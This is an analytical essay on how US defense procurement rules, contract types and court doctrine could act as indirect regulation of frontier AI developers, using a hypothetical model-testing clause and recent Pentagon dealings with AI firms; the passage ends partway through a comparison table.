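# Defense procurement conditions as indirect regulation of AI developers

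## How the Pentagon buys AI and what a contract condition can reach

Defense procurement conditions are rules a company accepts to win or keep business with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). Many set requirements for the goods, such as how thick a truck's armor must be. Others govern the seller, including how it secures its computers, whose equipment it may use, and what it must report. If Congress has not passed a law regulating an industry, conditions on sellers can take the place of one, at least for companies that want to sell to the government.

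Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in that position. As of December 2026, no federal statute regulating them is in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

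The White House has mostly relied on requests. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Another order and an accord with the industry followed in September, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The six companies in the accord are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. They have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026), but the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so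 a company that missed the date would break no law. States have begun to write their own rules, and the federal government has actively opposed those efforts, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon buys from most of these firms. In 2025 it announced deals with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million, and in May 2026 it agreed with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified networks. Vincent (2026) reports both in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, along with a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would use this purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes a general AI law.

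Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, calls the existing arrangement "regulation by contract" and thinks it a poor substitute for statute. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) mainly addresses rules on how the military uses AI, but one of its objections also applies to rules on the companies that make it. Unlike a statute, which covers everyone it describes, a contract binds only the parties who signed it. The reach of a contract condition therefore depends largely on who signs which contracts, and on how what Congress wants becomes part of them.

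### From an act of Congress to a signed clause

Congress makes most defense procurement policy in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which it passes every year. A typical section gives an order to the Secretary of Defense. That order usually binds a company only through a contract clause.

The standard clauses are in two rulebooks. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the primary set of rules for how federal agencies buy goods and services, according to the FAR Council. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds the Pentagon's own requirements, and a contractor has to read the two together.

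A rule about fuel is a fairly simple example of how an act of Congress becomes a contract condition. Section 843 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022 deals with fuel for overseas contingency operations. The Department of Defense opened DFARS Case 2022-D013 to implement it, then issued a final rule amending the DFARS. Companies bidding for these contracts must now certify that they will not supply fuel from a prohibited source, and must provide records that let the government verify their compliance with certain export control and anticorruption laws.

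The steps in between are much the same for any subject. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described them in *Defense Acquisitions* (2019). The staff who maintain the DFARS read the draft NDAA before it passes. After enactment, they open a case for each section that needs action, and a team from the military services and defense agencies drafts the text. The Pentagon publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments for at least 30 days. A White House office reviews the rule, generally within 90 days. The Pentagon then publishes the final rule, and contracting officers, who sign for the government, start putting the clause into contracts.

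The Pentagon has two faster methods. In "urgent and compelling" circumstances, it can put an interim rule into effect and collect comments afterwards. It can also issue a class deviation, an instruction that lets its buyers depart from the published rules for a whole category of contracts.

GAO measured how long this took for the 112 acquisition provisions of the 2010 to 2018 NDAAs that the Pentagon had implemented by October 2018. A class deviation took 187 days on average, an interim DFARS rule 322 days and a final DFARS rule 506 days. Thirty-two of the provisions that expressly called for new rules or guidance had a statutory deadline, and the staff met eight of those deadlines. Two sections of the 2012 act set deadlines that were impossible to meet, because they allowed 30 days and the minimum comment period alone would use that up.

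Those averages probably understate how long rules take, because they measure only the time to the first action, even if a final rule came later, and leave out provisions that were still unfinished. One unfinished provision dated from the 2013 act. The staff published a proposed rule for it, but Congress repealed the provision in 2018 before any final rule appeared. Another section, from the 2018 act, required the Pentagon to remove unnecessary clauses from its commercial purchases. The Department of Defense (2024) proposed a rule for it in November 2023 and made the final version effective a year later, almost seven years after the act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that parts of the 2026 NDAA must also wait for new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer. Such delays are a serious problem for a condition on frontier AI, because by the time the clause exists, the developer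 may be several models past the one that worried Congress.

The government is also rewriting the rulebooks. The law firm Wiley's guide *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that the Pentagon put a shortened DFARS into force through class deviations from February 1, 2026, with public comment to follow. Formal rulemaking on the FAR began in June with the first four of twelve planned proposals, according to the firm's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Those proposals include a sunset process, under which officials would review the rules at least every four years. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) presents this process as a guard against regulatory growth. In such a review, officials could more easily drop a condition they had added on their own authority than one Congress wrote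 into statute, which should survive.

Officials also add conditions on their own authority, without an act of Congress requiring them. Tillipman notes that in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering that AI contracts include a term allowing "any lawful use" of the model, with 180 days to comply.

### Sold directly, or inside another firm's platform

The company that signs with the government is the prime contractor. A subcontractor supplies the prime and has no contract with the government for that work. Software purchases can also involve an integrator, which combines products from many firms into one working system, and a cloud reseller, which sells access to another company's software through its own cloud service or catalog. One firm can hold several of these roles at once.

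Some clauses bind only the prime contractor, while others have a flow-down requirement, which means the prime contractor must put the same clause into its subcontracts. The DFARS clause on safeguarding sensitive defense information has this requirement, so a parts supplier that has never dealt with the Pentagon may still have to meet a Pentagon standard for computer security.

The military gets AI models both ways, and it got Anthropic's model Claude both ways at the same time. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, with a $200 million ceiling. It was an "other transaction agreement", a negotiated contract outside most of the standard procurement rules.

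The second route ran through Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir is the prime software integrator for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. The system combines drone video, satellite images and other data on a single map, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Its text tools need a large language model, which Palantir obtains from an AI company. On classified networks, that company was Anthropic. Claude ran in a Palantir system on Amazon's cloud, under an arrangement the three firms announced in 2024 (Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*). Fortune (2026) credits Palantir's and Amazon's infrastructure with making Claude's classified work possible.

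In a direct sale, the developer can read every condition before it signs. When Anthropic's model is embedded in Palantir's product, the Pentagon's conditions bind Palantir, and they bind Anthropic only if a clause flows down or Palantir writes something equivalent into its own commercial agreement. Tillipman likewise points out that when an integrator stands between the developer and the government, the developer's own government contract may not settle how the military uses the model. Axios mentions Defense Llama, a version of Meta's openly available Llama model that Scale AI offered for defense work. Meta need not be a party to such a sale.

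The Pentagon can still put pressure on a developer through the prime contractor. When it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, Pentagon vendors had to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work, according to CSIS. Anthropic could lose that business even if its own contract stayed the same. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that replacing one model with another is simple. The work around the model takes longer, because staff must disconnect each integration separately and the replacement has to pass security reviews.

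### Four depths of reach

Conditions differ greatly in how much of a company they touch. It helps to sort them by depth, from the shallowest to the deepest:

1. The delivered product. The Pentagon tests the model that it receives, and rejects it if it fails.
2. The work done under the contract. The company's engineers may not use a Chinese model to write code for a Pentagon project, though they may use it for other customers.
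3. The company systems that hold government data. The servers that store Pentagon files must meet a security standard, whatever else runs on them.
4. The company's whole business. Every model that the firm trains must go through a certain safety test, including models that it will never sell to the government.

Recent legislation on AI mostly governs what the Pentagon acquires and uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the relevant sections. Section 1532 forbids the Pentagon to acquire or use AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a framework for assessing models, with performance standards and testing procedures. Section 1513 orders physical and cybersecurity requirements for the procurement of AI systems. These could reach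 further into a developer's operations, depending on how much of its own premises and networks the eventual rules cover.

Conditions of the fourth kind are rarer. One example is Section 889 of the 2019 NDAA, which bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Huawei equipment, even in parts of its business unrelated to the government.

The boundaries between these depths are less firm for frontier AI than they appear in the list. A truck maker can build an armored truck for the army without changing its civilian trucks, but training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will normally want to sell the same model, or close relatives of it, to everybody. A condition on how the delivered model was trained would then shape the public product too, although it formally covers only the first depth. A developer can avoid this by making a separate government version, and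 Anthropic already had one in Claude Gov. A separate version works well for conditions on how a model answers, which a company can change late in development, but much less well for conditions on the original training run or on who can access the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone stealing the model would need to copy.

The Banks and Gillibrand bill shows how this could happen. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report, among many other things, who has access to their model weights. If a company uses the same weights for the Pentagon and the public, its report would also describe its ordinary operations.

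### Five questions to ask of any condition

A condition can look formidable in the text of a law and bind almost nobody. Whether it has a real effect on a company comes down to five questions:

1. Does the condition attach? It has to be in a contract that the company signed, and many are not. In the 2024 rule on commercial purchases, the Department of Defense (2024) listed the safeguarding clause among those that do not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf items. Under the rewritten DFARS, Wiley's guide explains, if the instructions for using a clause do not mention commercial products and services, the clause does not apply to them. AI developers sell mostly commercial products.
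2. How far does it reach? This is a matter of the four depths, and of whether the duty flows down to subcontractors.
3. Who checks? It may be nobody beyond the company officer who signs a certificate. The fuel rule adds records that the government can inspect, and other regimes send in an outside assessor. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would have companies renew their certification at least every 90 days.
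4. What is the sanction? The government can end a contract, refuse the next one or go to court over a false certificate. At the far end it can try to shut a company out of defense work altogether.
5. Can the firm walk away? A contract condition differs from a law in that a company can refuse it by giving up the sale. How free that choice is depends on what the sale is worth to the company and on what the government does next.

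Anthropic tested the last of these when it refused the "any lawful use" term, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

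## The government's power to regulate through contracts, and its limits

A company that dislikes a Pentagon condition can refuse it. It can also argue in court that the government had no power to impose it. Whether it would win depends largely on whether Congress or the President wrote the condition, and on how far the condition reaches beyond what the government is buying.

As a concrete example of the deepest kind of condition, suppose that every Pentagon AI contract required a safety test for every model the firm trains. This "testing clause" would raise nearly every legal problem that a contract condition can raise.

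### The government as a buyer

The basic doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Congress had required companies that sold to the government to pay at least the minimum wage prevailing in their locality. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins defined the locality for steelmakers very broadly, and several of them sued. The Court dismissed the case, reasoning that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private business does, and that nobody has a right to sell to it on other terms.

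In *Perkins*, the Court decided only that the steelmakers could not sue, so it didn't quite settle what terms the government can set, though lawyers often cite it as if it did. Firms can now get into court much more easily. In 1995, in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (FindLaw), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let business groups challenge a contracting order before the government had punished anyone under it. The court reasoned that the order caused enough hardship by making employers choose between giving up a legal right and risking their contracts. On that reasoning, a developer could challenge the testing clause without breaking it first.

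### When buying becomes regulating

Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. The state argued that it was merely choosing its suppliers, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986). It found that the state was punishing labor violations, a job Congress had given to a federal board, and that the rule had nothing to do with getting better or cheaper goods.

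The Court reached the opposite result in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbor and required every contractor on the project to accept a labor agreement that ruled out strikes. The Court allowed this because the agency was managing one construction job and wanted the work finished on time, as any private owner would.

Both cases involved states, which cannot override federal law. The D.C. Circuit applied the same distinction to a president in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996). Bill Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with employers who hired permanent replacements during a lawful strike, although federal labor law allowed such hiring. The judges struck down the order because they saw it as an attempt to set labor policy for thousands of companies, far beyond what the government needed as a customer. Clinton replied in his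 *Statement on the Circuit Court Decision on Replacement Workers* (1996) that the order promoted the economic and efficient administration of federal contracts. His lawyers asked for a rehearing and lost. According to the second opinion on FindLaw, they had already conceded that a president cannot issue an order that conflicts with a statutory prohibition.

The government later argued that courts should review contract conditions more leniently because firms can always do business elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit (2003) rejected that argument, at least for labor law. It reasoned that the government's role as a buyer does not protect a condition that is regulatory. The court still upheld the order in that case, which only required contractors to post notices about employees' rights over union dues, because it found no conflict with the labor statute.

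In each of these cases, the company could point to a federal labor statute that the condition might contradict. No such statute exists for frontier AI, so developers cannot yet make that argument against the testing clause. A federal AI statute might therefore give them a better case against the President's conditions than they have today. If Congress passed one of the pending bills and told a regulator in the Commerce Department to decide which models need testing, a developer could argue that a presidential clause requiring different tests conflicted with the new law.

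### Congress can do more than the President

Congress can amend any earlier statute that conflicts with a contract condition it wants to impose, and it has wide constitutional powers over military supply. During the Second World War it passed the Renegotiation Act, which let the government recover excessive profits from war contracts. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *Lichter v. United States* (1948). According to Justia's summary, the Court considered it a necessary and proper use of the war powers, especially the power to raise and support armies. Requiring a contractor to run safety tests seems a milder demand than taking back its profits.

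A president who wants to add a condition for all federal contractors usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949 (formally the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act). It lets the President prescribe policies that he "considers necessary to carry out" the act, as the Eleventh Circuit (2022) quotes it, and that are consistent with it. The act's purpose is to provide an economical and efficient procurement system. Courts have disagreed for decades about how much a president can do under that language.

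*AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) is the leading case for a generous reading of the president's procurement power. To fight inflation, Jimmy Carter asked companies to hold down wages and prices voluntarily, then made compliance a condition of federal contracts above $5 million. The D.C. Circuit upheld the condition because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, to the goals of economy and efficiency. It reasoned that the government would pay less if contractors restrained their prices. The judges accepted that the government might pay more on some contracts, where the cheapest bidder had ignored the guidelines, but thought the program would save money overall. They also warned that they were not giving presidents a blank check.

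The test came under strain when Joe Biden required contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The rule covered employees who worked on or in connection with a federal contract and anyone who shared a workplace with them. Here too, the administration argued that the rule would improve efficiency, because fewer sick workers would mean fewer delays. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit held that Biden had probably exceeded his authority, but it narrowed a nationwide injunction so that it mainly protected the states and the trade group that had sued. In the main passage, which the law firm Schwabe reproduces, the court reasoned that an agency's power to write contract terms does not show that Congress meant to grant a general power to require vaccination.

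The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld it in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but the court later vacated that decision as moot because Biden had withdrawn the order. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied a much stricter test to Biden's minimum wage for contractors. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) explains that under this test the President can only carry out an operative provision of the Procurement Act, and that those provisions generally govern how the government buys, not how contractors run their businesses. The Tenth Circuit upheld the same wage order, following the D.C. Circuit's broader view. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

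This split favors frontier developers, because a company can generally sue a federal agency in its home district. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, in the Ninth Circuit, and SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas, in the Fifth. All four could therefore sue where judges read the President's power narrowly. The government might answer that a dispute over the terms of a contract competition belongs in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, and a developer would have to win that argument first.

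### Sixty years of Executive Order 11246

The strict reading is hard to reconcile with Executive Order 11246, the most ambitious use of federal contracts to change how American companies behave. Lyndon Johnson signed the order in 1965, and it prohibited employment discrimination by federal contractors and subcontractors. Larger contractors also had to write affirmative action plans setting out how they would recruit and promote minorities and, from 1967, women. The Labor Department could inspect their records and, in serious cases, bar them from future contracts.

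These duties also covered people who did not work on federal contracts. A manufacturer with one such contract generally had to follow the rules at its other plants too, unless the Labor Department agreed that a plant was separate enough to exempt. The order therefore covered as much of a company as the testing clause would, and a president could impose it by signing it.

Courts mostly accepted Executive Order 11246, which barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment. In 1971 the Third Circuit upheld the Philadelphia Plan, which set minority hiring goals for builders on federally funded projects, partly because the government had an interest in drawing on the largest possible pool of workers. But in 1981, in *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman*, the Fourth Circuit refused to let the Labor Department apply the order to insurers that sold workers' compensation policies to contractors,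 because it found the connection between an insurer's hiring and the price the government paid too weak.

The order had two advantages that an order on AI testing would lack. Congress had outlawed most employment discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the order's central prohibition matched national law. In 1972, Congress considered curbing the program but left it in place.

On January 21, 2025, Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14173, which revoked Executive Order 11246 and ended a regime that had been law for 60 years, according to the employment lawyer Dawn Siler-Nixon. The new order requires every federal contractor and grant recipient to certify that it does not operate "any programs promoting DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that violate federal antidiscrimination law. Each must also agree that its compliance with that law is material to the government's decision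 to pay. This agreement is meant to support claims under the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe triple damages. Whistleblowers can sue under the act on the government's behalf.

### What courts have done with the certification

In February 2025 Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland blocked the certification nationwide. According to the law firm BCLP, one of his reasons was that it applied to all of a contractor's DEI programs, including those that no federal money supported. On the government's appeal, the Fourth Circuit held in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* (2026) that the challengers could sue because they stood to lose money, but it vacated the injunction.

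The challengers' main difficulty was that they had attacked the certification on its face, and its text covers only programs that are already illegal. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit's Narrow Ruling on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* stresses that the judges did not define unlawful DEI or approve the way the administration was enforcing its orders. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that an organization may have to certify first and then defend the legality of its programs in a risky False Claims Act suit. The plaintiffs dropped the case in June 2026.

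In *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump* (2025), an Illinois judge took a different view and blocked the Labor Department from enforcing the certification. The ruling depended on the word "promoting". The judge wrote that the First Amendment protects even people who advocate breaking the law, unless they are inciting it (quoted in Nonprofit Issues, *IL Court requires funding for women in trades*). The National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026) reports that when the Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal in January 2026, the judges criticized the government most sharply, and that it had still not explained where lawful DEI ends.

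Local governments have had more success by challenging agencies' authority and reasons for imposing the conditions. In June 2026 a federal court in Seattle stopped agencies from imposing DEI and gender conditions on grants to a group of cities and counties. According to HR Law Watch (2026), the court did so because the agencies could not identify a statute that authorized the conditions and because the conditions had no apparent relationship to the grants. The ruling protects only those plaintiffs and concerns grants, so it does not bind a court reviewing a Pentagon contract. But a developer could raise the same two objections to a testing clause that an agency had written on its own.

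Meanwhile, the administration has written a narrower clause. Executive Order 14398, of March 2026, bans "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by contractors and requires them to impose the same ban on subcontractors at every tier. The clause, as set out in the White House's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), begins "In connection with the performance of work under this contract", a limit that the earlier certification lacks. Abelson, who had blocked the 2025 certification, declined to block this clause in October. Wiessner's *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (2026) reports that Abelson found the clause prohibits only intentional racial discrimination, which federal law already prohibits. The challengers' lawyers say the judge also confirmed that the clause covers only work on the contract that contains it. A separate suit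 by 19 states and Washington, DC, is pending.

The government has thus defended its DEI conditions largely by arguing that they add no new duty. It could not defend the testing clause that way, because the clause would create a duty that federal law does not impose on anyone.

### Conditions that touch on speech

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits Congress as well as the President. Under it, the government cannot make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it was free to withhold the benefit.

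The main case for contractors is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keenan Umbehr hauled trash for a county in Kansas and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a contractor from losing work in retaliation for speech, although judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California found unlawful retaliation against Anthropic but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

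In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress can decide what its money pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program.

The rule in that case protects speech, but most contract conditions regulate conduct, and *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is the better guide to those. Congress had threatened to withhold federal funds from universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out, and the Court unanimously upheld the law. The law regulated what schools did, and Congress could have ordered them to admit the recruiters without offering any money.

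### The testing clause under a statute and under an order

If Congress enacted the testing clause, it would very probably stand, because running a test is conduct rather than speech. Congress could almost certainly require AI companies to test their models directly, under its power over interstate commerce, so it can also make testing a condition of a contract. A developer's best arguments would be about the details of the clause. A duty to publish the results would raise a First Amendment question, though courts are usually more tolerant of factual disclosures than of compelled opinions. A requirement that developers declare, as their own belief, that advanced AI threatens humanity would conflict with *Alliance for Open Society*. And a company targeted by name could claim that the clause was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial.

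A presidential order is much more open to legal challenge, and the risk depends on which models it covers. Testing a model the Pentagon is buying is ordinary quality control, and even the strict courts should allow it. The case is less certain for a model the developer might offer to the Pentagon next year. For models the government will never buy, the President would need an argument like the one in *Kahn*, that companies that test all their models are more reliable suppliers and cost the government less in the long run. The D.C. Circuit might accept that, although the savings are harder to trace than the lower prices on government purchases that Carter could point to. The order would probably fail in the Ninth or Fifth Circuit.

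The President could instead have the Defense Secretary add the clause under the Pentagon's own buying authority, without using the Procurement Act, much as Hegseth did with the "any lawful use" term. That term, however, concerns how the military uses a product it has bought. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 lets agencies include restrictive conditions in a competition only as far as their needs require or the law authorizes. The Pentagon would therefore have to explain why it needs tests of models it is not buying, unless a statute authorized the clause.

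A narrower order would be safer. It could cover only the models a developer offers to the government and any others built on the same weights. Because government and public models share so much, this order would still cover much of what developers release. It would not cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, which may well be its most capable.

Any order would also last only as long as presidents wanted it. Biden's vaccine and minimum wage conditions were revoked before the Supreme Court ruled on them, and Trump ended the affirmative action rules on his second day back in office.

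## Contract types that leave standard conditions out

The testing clause might not bind any frontier developer, even if Congress enacted it and every court upheld it. The Pentagon can buy AI through agreements that omit most or all of the clauses found in standard contracts.

### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements get their name from a law that lets agencies enter into transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. An other transaction agreement is a binding deal for money, but it isn't a procurement contract under the procurement statutes, so the FAR, the DFARS and most of those statutes don't apply to it.

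The other transaction authority that matters most for AI, 10 U.S.C. § 4022, covers prototypes, which under the statute also include pilot projects and novel uses of commercial technology for defense purposes. A chatbot that millions of people already use can therefore be a prototype when a military headquarters tries it out for planning. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without another competition. The production deal can also be an other transaction, so the standard clauses may not appear at any stage.

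The Pentagon can use § 4022 only if a deal meets one of four conditions. The easiest for an AI purchase to meet is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" or nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent. A deal also qualifies if all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, if someone other than the federal government pays at least a third of the cost, or if a senior official finds exceptional circumstances.

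A company counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has not performed a Pentagon contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how large contractors track their costs. Fixed-price commercial sales are generally exempt from those standards, so even a trillion-dollar technology company can be nontraditional. Frontier developers sell mostly commercial services and should usually qualify. The 2026 NDAA also expands the category by raising the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

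These agreements are exempt from the Competition in Contracting Act, the Cost Accounting Standards and the duty to give the government certified cost and pricing data, among other laws. Officials must still hold a competition where practicable, procurement ethics rules apply, and a company that lies to get paid can still face a False Claims Act suit. Congress can also write a law broadly enough to cover these agreements. The DeepSeek ban should cover them, because it limits what the Pentagon itself may acquire or use under any type of agreement.

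The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transactions either, according to the Pentagon's guide, which Tillipman cites. Under the act, which applies to procurement contracts, a company files a claim with the contracting officer and can appeal the decision to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The parties to an other transaction may copy these procedures into their agreement, but they do not have to. A developer could probably still sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, but it would have to rely on the agreement's terms.

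The parties therefore have to write many of the terms that a FAR contract would include. They need to settle who owns the data and any improvements to the model, who may inspect the company's records, what security it must maintain, when either side may stop, and who decides a dispute. The developer has no contractual duty to run safety tests unless the agreement requires them, and it may have no right to suspend service unless the agreement grants one.

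This freedom can also help a Pentagon that wants strict conditions. It could put the testing clause into an other transaction agreement without the rulemaking that a new DFARS clause normally needs. But it would have to persuade each developer separately, and the official who negotiated the next agreement could drop the clause without telling the public. Outsiders often cannot find out what type of agreement a company has signed. Tillipman points out that when OpenAI announced its 2026 deal with the Pentagon, it did not say whether the deal was an other transaction, a FAR contract or a commercial agreement with an integrator.

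### Buying what the public buys

A FAR contract restores the standard clauses, but only some of them if the government is buying a commercial product or service. Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, new procurement statutes do not apply to commercial purchases unless Congress expressly says they do or officials find in writing that an exemption would not be in the government's interest. The reasoning was that a company with thousands of private customers would not redesign its business for one public customer, and that the market already constrains its prices and quality.

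Section 1821 of the 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to list the defense-unique clauses that apply to its commercial purchases. According to Crowell & Moring, a clause on the list can be based on a statute, an executive order or an acquisition policy. A testing clause ordered by the President could therefore be listed, unless a court struck it down.

Off-the-shelf items get a broader exemption. These are goods, such as ordinary laptops, that a company sells to the public in substantial quantities and offers to the government unchanged. Frontier AI fits this definition poorly because the definition covers supplies, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. A government version like Claude Gov has also been modified. Developers may therefore have to rely on the general commercial exemption, which allows some tailoring but leaves more clauses in place.

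Subcontracts get even fewer clauses. Section 1824 of the 2026 NDAA prohibits the Pentagon from requiring prime contractors to include a clause in commercial subcontracts unless it is on the new list. A prime contractor can still ask its AI supplier to accept more clauses, but the supplier can refuse, and a prime that needs the best available model may not insist.

Congress can change this default. The Huawei ban in Section 889, for example, applies to commercial purchases, and an AI condition could too. The danger is that drafters could leave out commercial services by mistake and nobody would notice. If the instructions for the testing clause didn't mention those services, the clause could bind a shipbuilder with a small AI team but not OpenAI.

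### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Section 1826 of the 2026 NDAA exempts nontraditional contractors from several requirements even under ordinary contracts. According to Crowell & Moring, these include requirements on certified cost or pricing data, the FAR's rules on which costs the government will pay, and requirements for certain business systems, such as those for accounting. The Pentagon can withdraw the exemption only if the head of the contracting activity approves and Congress is notified, so the firm expects withdrawals to be rare.

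None of these requirements concerns model safety, and losing them does not directly weaken any condition on AI. But cost audits and system reviews are among the main reasons government staff examine a contractor's internal operations at all. If a developer is exempt from them, the government would have to assign separate inspectors to enforce a future safety condition.

Other sections steer more purchases toward the commercial route and keep them there. Section 1822 requires the Pentagon to follow a set process, including market research that involves senior staff, before it decides that no commercial product meets its needs. An official who wanted a contract with more conditions for an AI model might have to go through that process first. Section 1823 lets the Pentagon move a wider range of commercial products from a competitive first award to production without a second competition. Skipping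 that competition may well speed up delivery, but it also removes a natural opportunity to add conditions.

The FAR overhaul has the same aim. The administration calls it the most significant reform in the FAR's 41-year history. According to Tillipman, its main elements are a preference for commercial buying, faster ways to buy, and a rollback of requirements not set by statute. Tillipman objects that as the government removes these defaults, more depends on what the parties negotiate in each deal. An AI condition set by statute should survive the rollback, but it would still apply only to the types of purchase it covers.

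### The House proposals for 2027

Two sections of the House defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further. Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, released a draft on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The sections were numbered 802 and 813 in that draft and became 803 and 823 when the committee reported the bill in June.

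Section 803 (formerly 802) would bar the Pentagon from putting any FAR or DFARS clause in a commercial contract if the clause is not on the official lists. It would also keep off those lists any clause substantially similar to one that those regulations already require for commercial purchases. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark* presents the section as a clarification, intended to stop clauses written for negotiated contracts from duplicating commercial ones. The reported text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is much broader, because it would exclude an unlisted clause even if no other clause covered the subject.

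The section limits clauses taken from the FAR and the DFARS, so it may not cover terms that officials write for a particular deal. A testing clause that went through public comment would need a place on the list, while an "any lawful use" term that stayed out of the DFARS might not. Officials still could not write whatever terms they liked, because the FAR has long required a waiver for terms that depart from customary commercial practice. Even so, the section would restrict the conditions that are easiest for the public to see.

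Section 823 (formerly section 813) would replace the four conditions for using § 4022. An official would need only one of four new reasons, including that an other transaction is expected to deliver a capability to the armed forces faster than other methods. Almost any AI purchase could meet that test. Nontraditional contractor participation and cost sharing would become factors for the official to consider.

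This would change little for frontier developers that already qualify. It would matter more for traditional defense contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, which today must bring in a nontraditional partner, get a third of the funding from outside the federal government or obtain an exception. If they sold more AI systems through other transactions, those deals would not include the clauses that now bind them, or any that would have flowed down to the developer of the model used in the system.

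Neither section is law. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The war in Iran largely determined both votes. The two chambers were still reconciling their bills in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The acquisition part of the Senate bill, as listed on the website Bill Sponsor, has no section with a heading like that of either House proposal. The closest is section 817, on reporting about other transactions.

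### One model bought three ways

Three parts of the Pentagon could buy the same model in different ways. A research office could sign an other transaction agreement with the developer. A logistics agency could buy subscriptions under a FAR contract for commercial services. An intelligence unit could get the model inside an integrator's platform, which the integrator sells under its own FAR contract.

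| Route | What binds the developer | What binds only the integrator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other transaction | The terms it negotiated, and general laws such as the False Claims Act | Nothing, as there is no integrator | Mainly what the agreement provides |
| FAR commercial contract | The clauses required for commercial purchases, including the Huawei ban | Nothing, as there is no integrator | The developer can claim under the Contract Disputes Act; the government can terminate |
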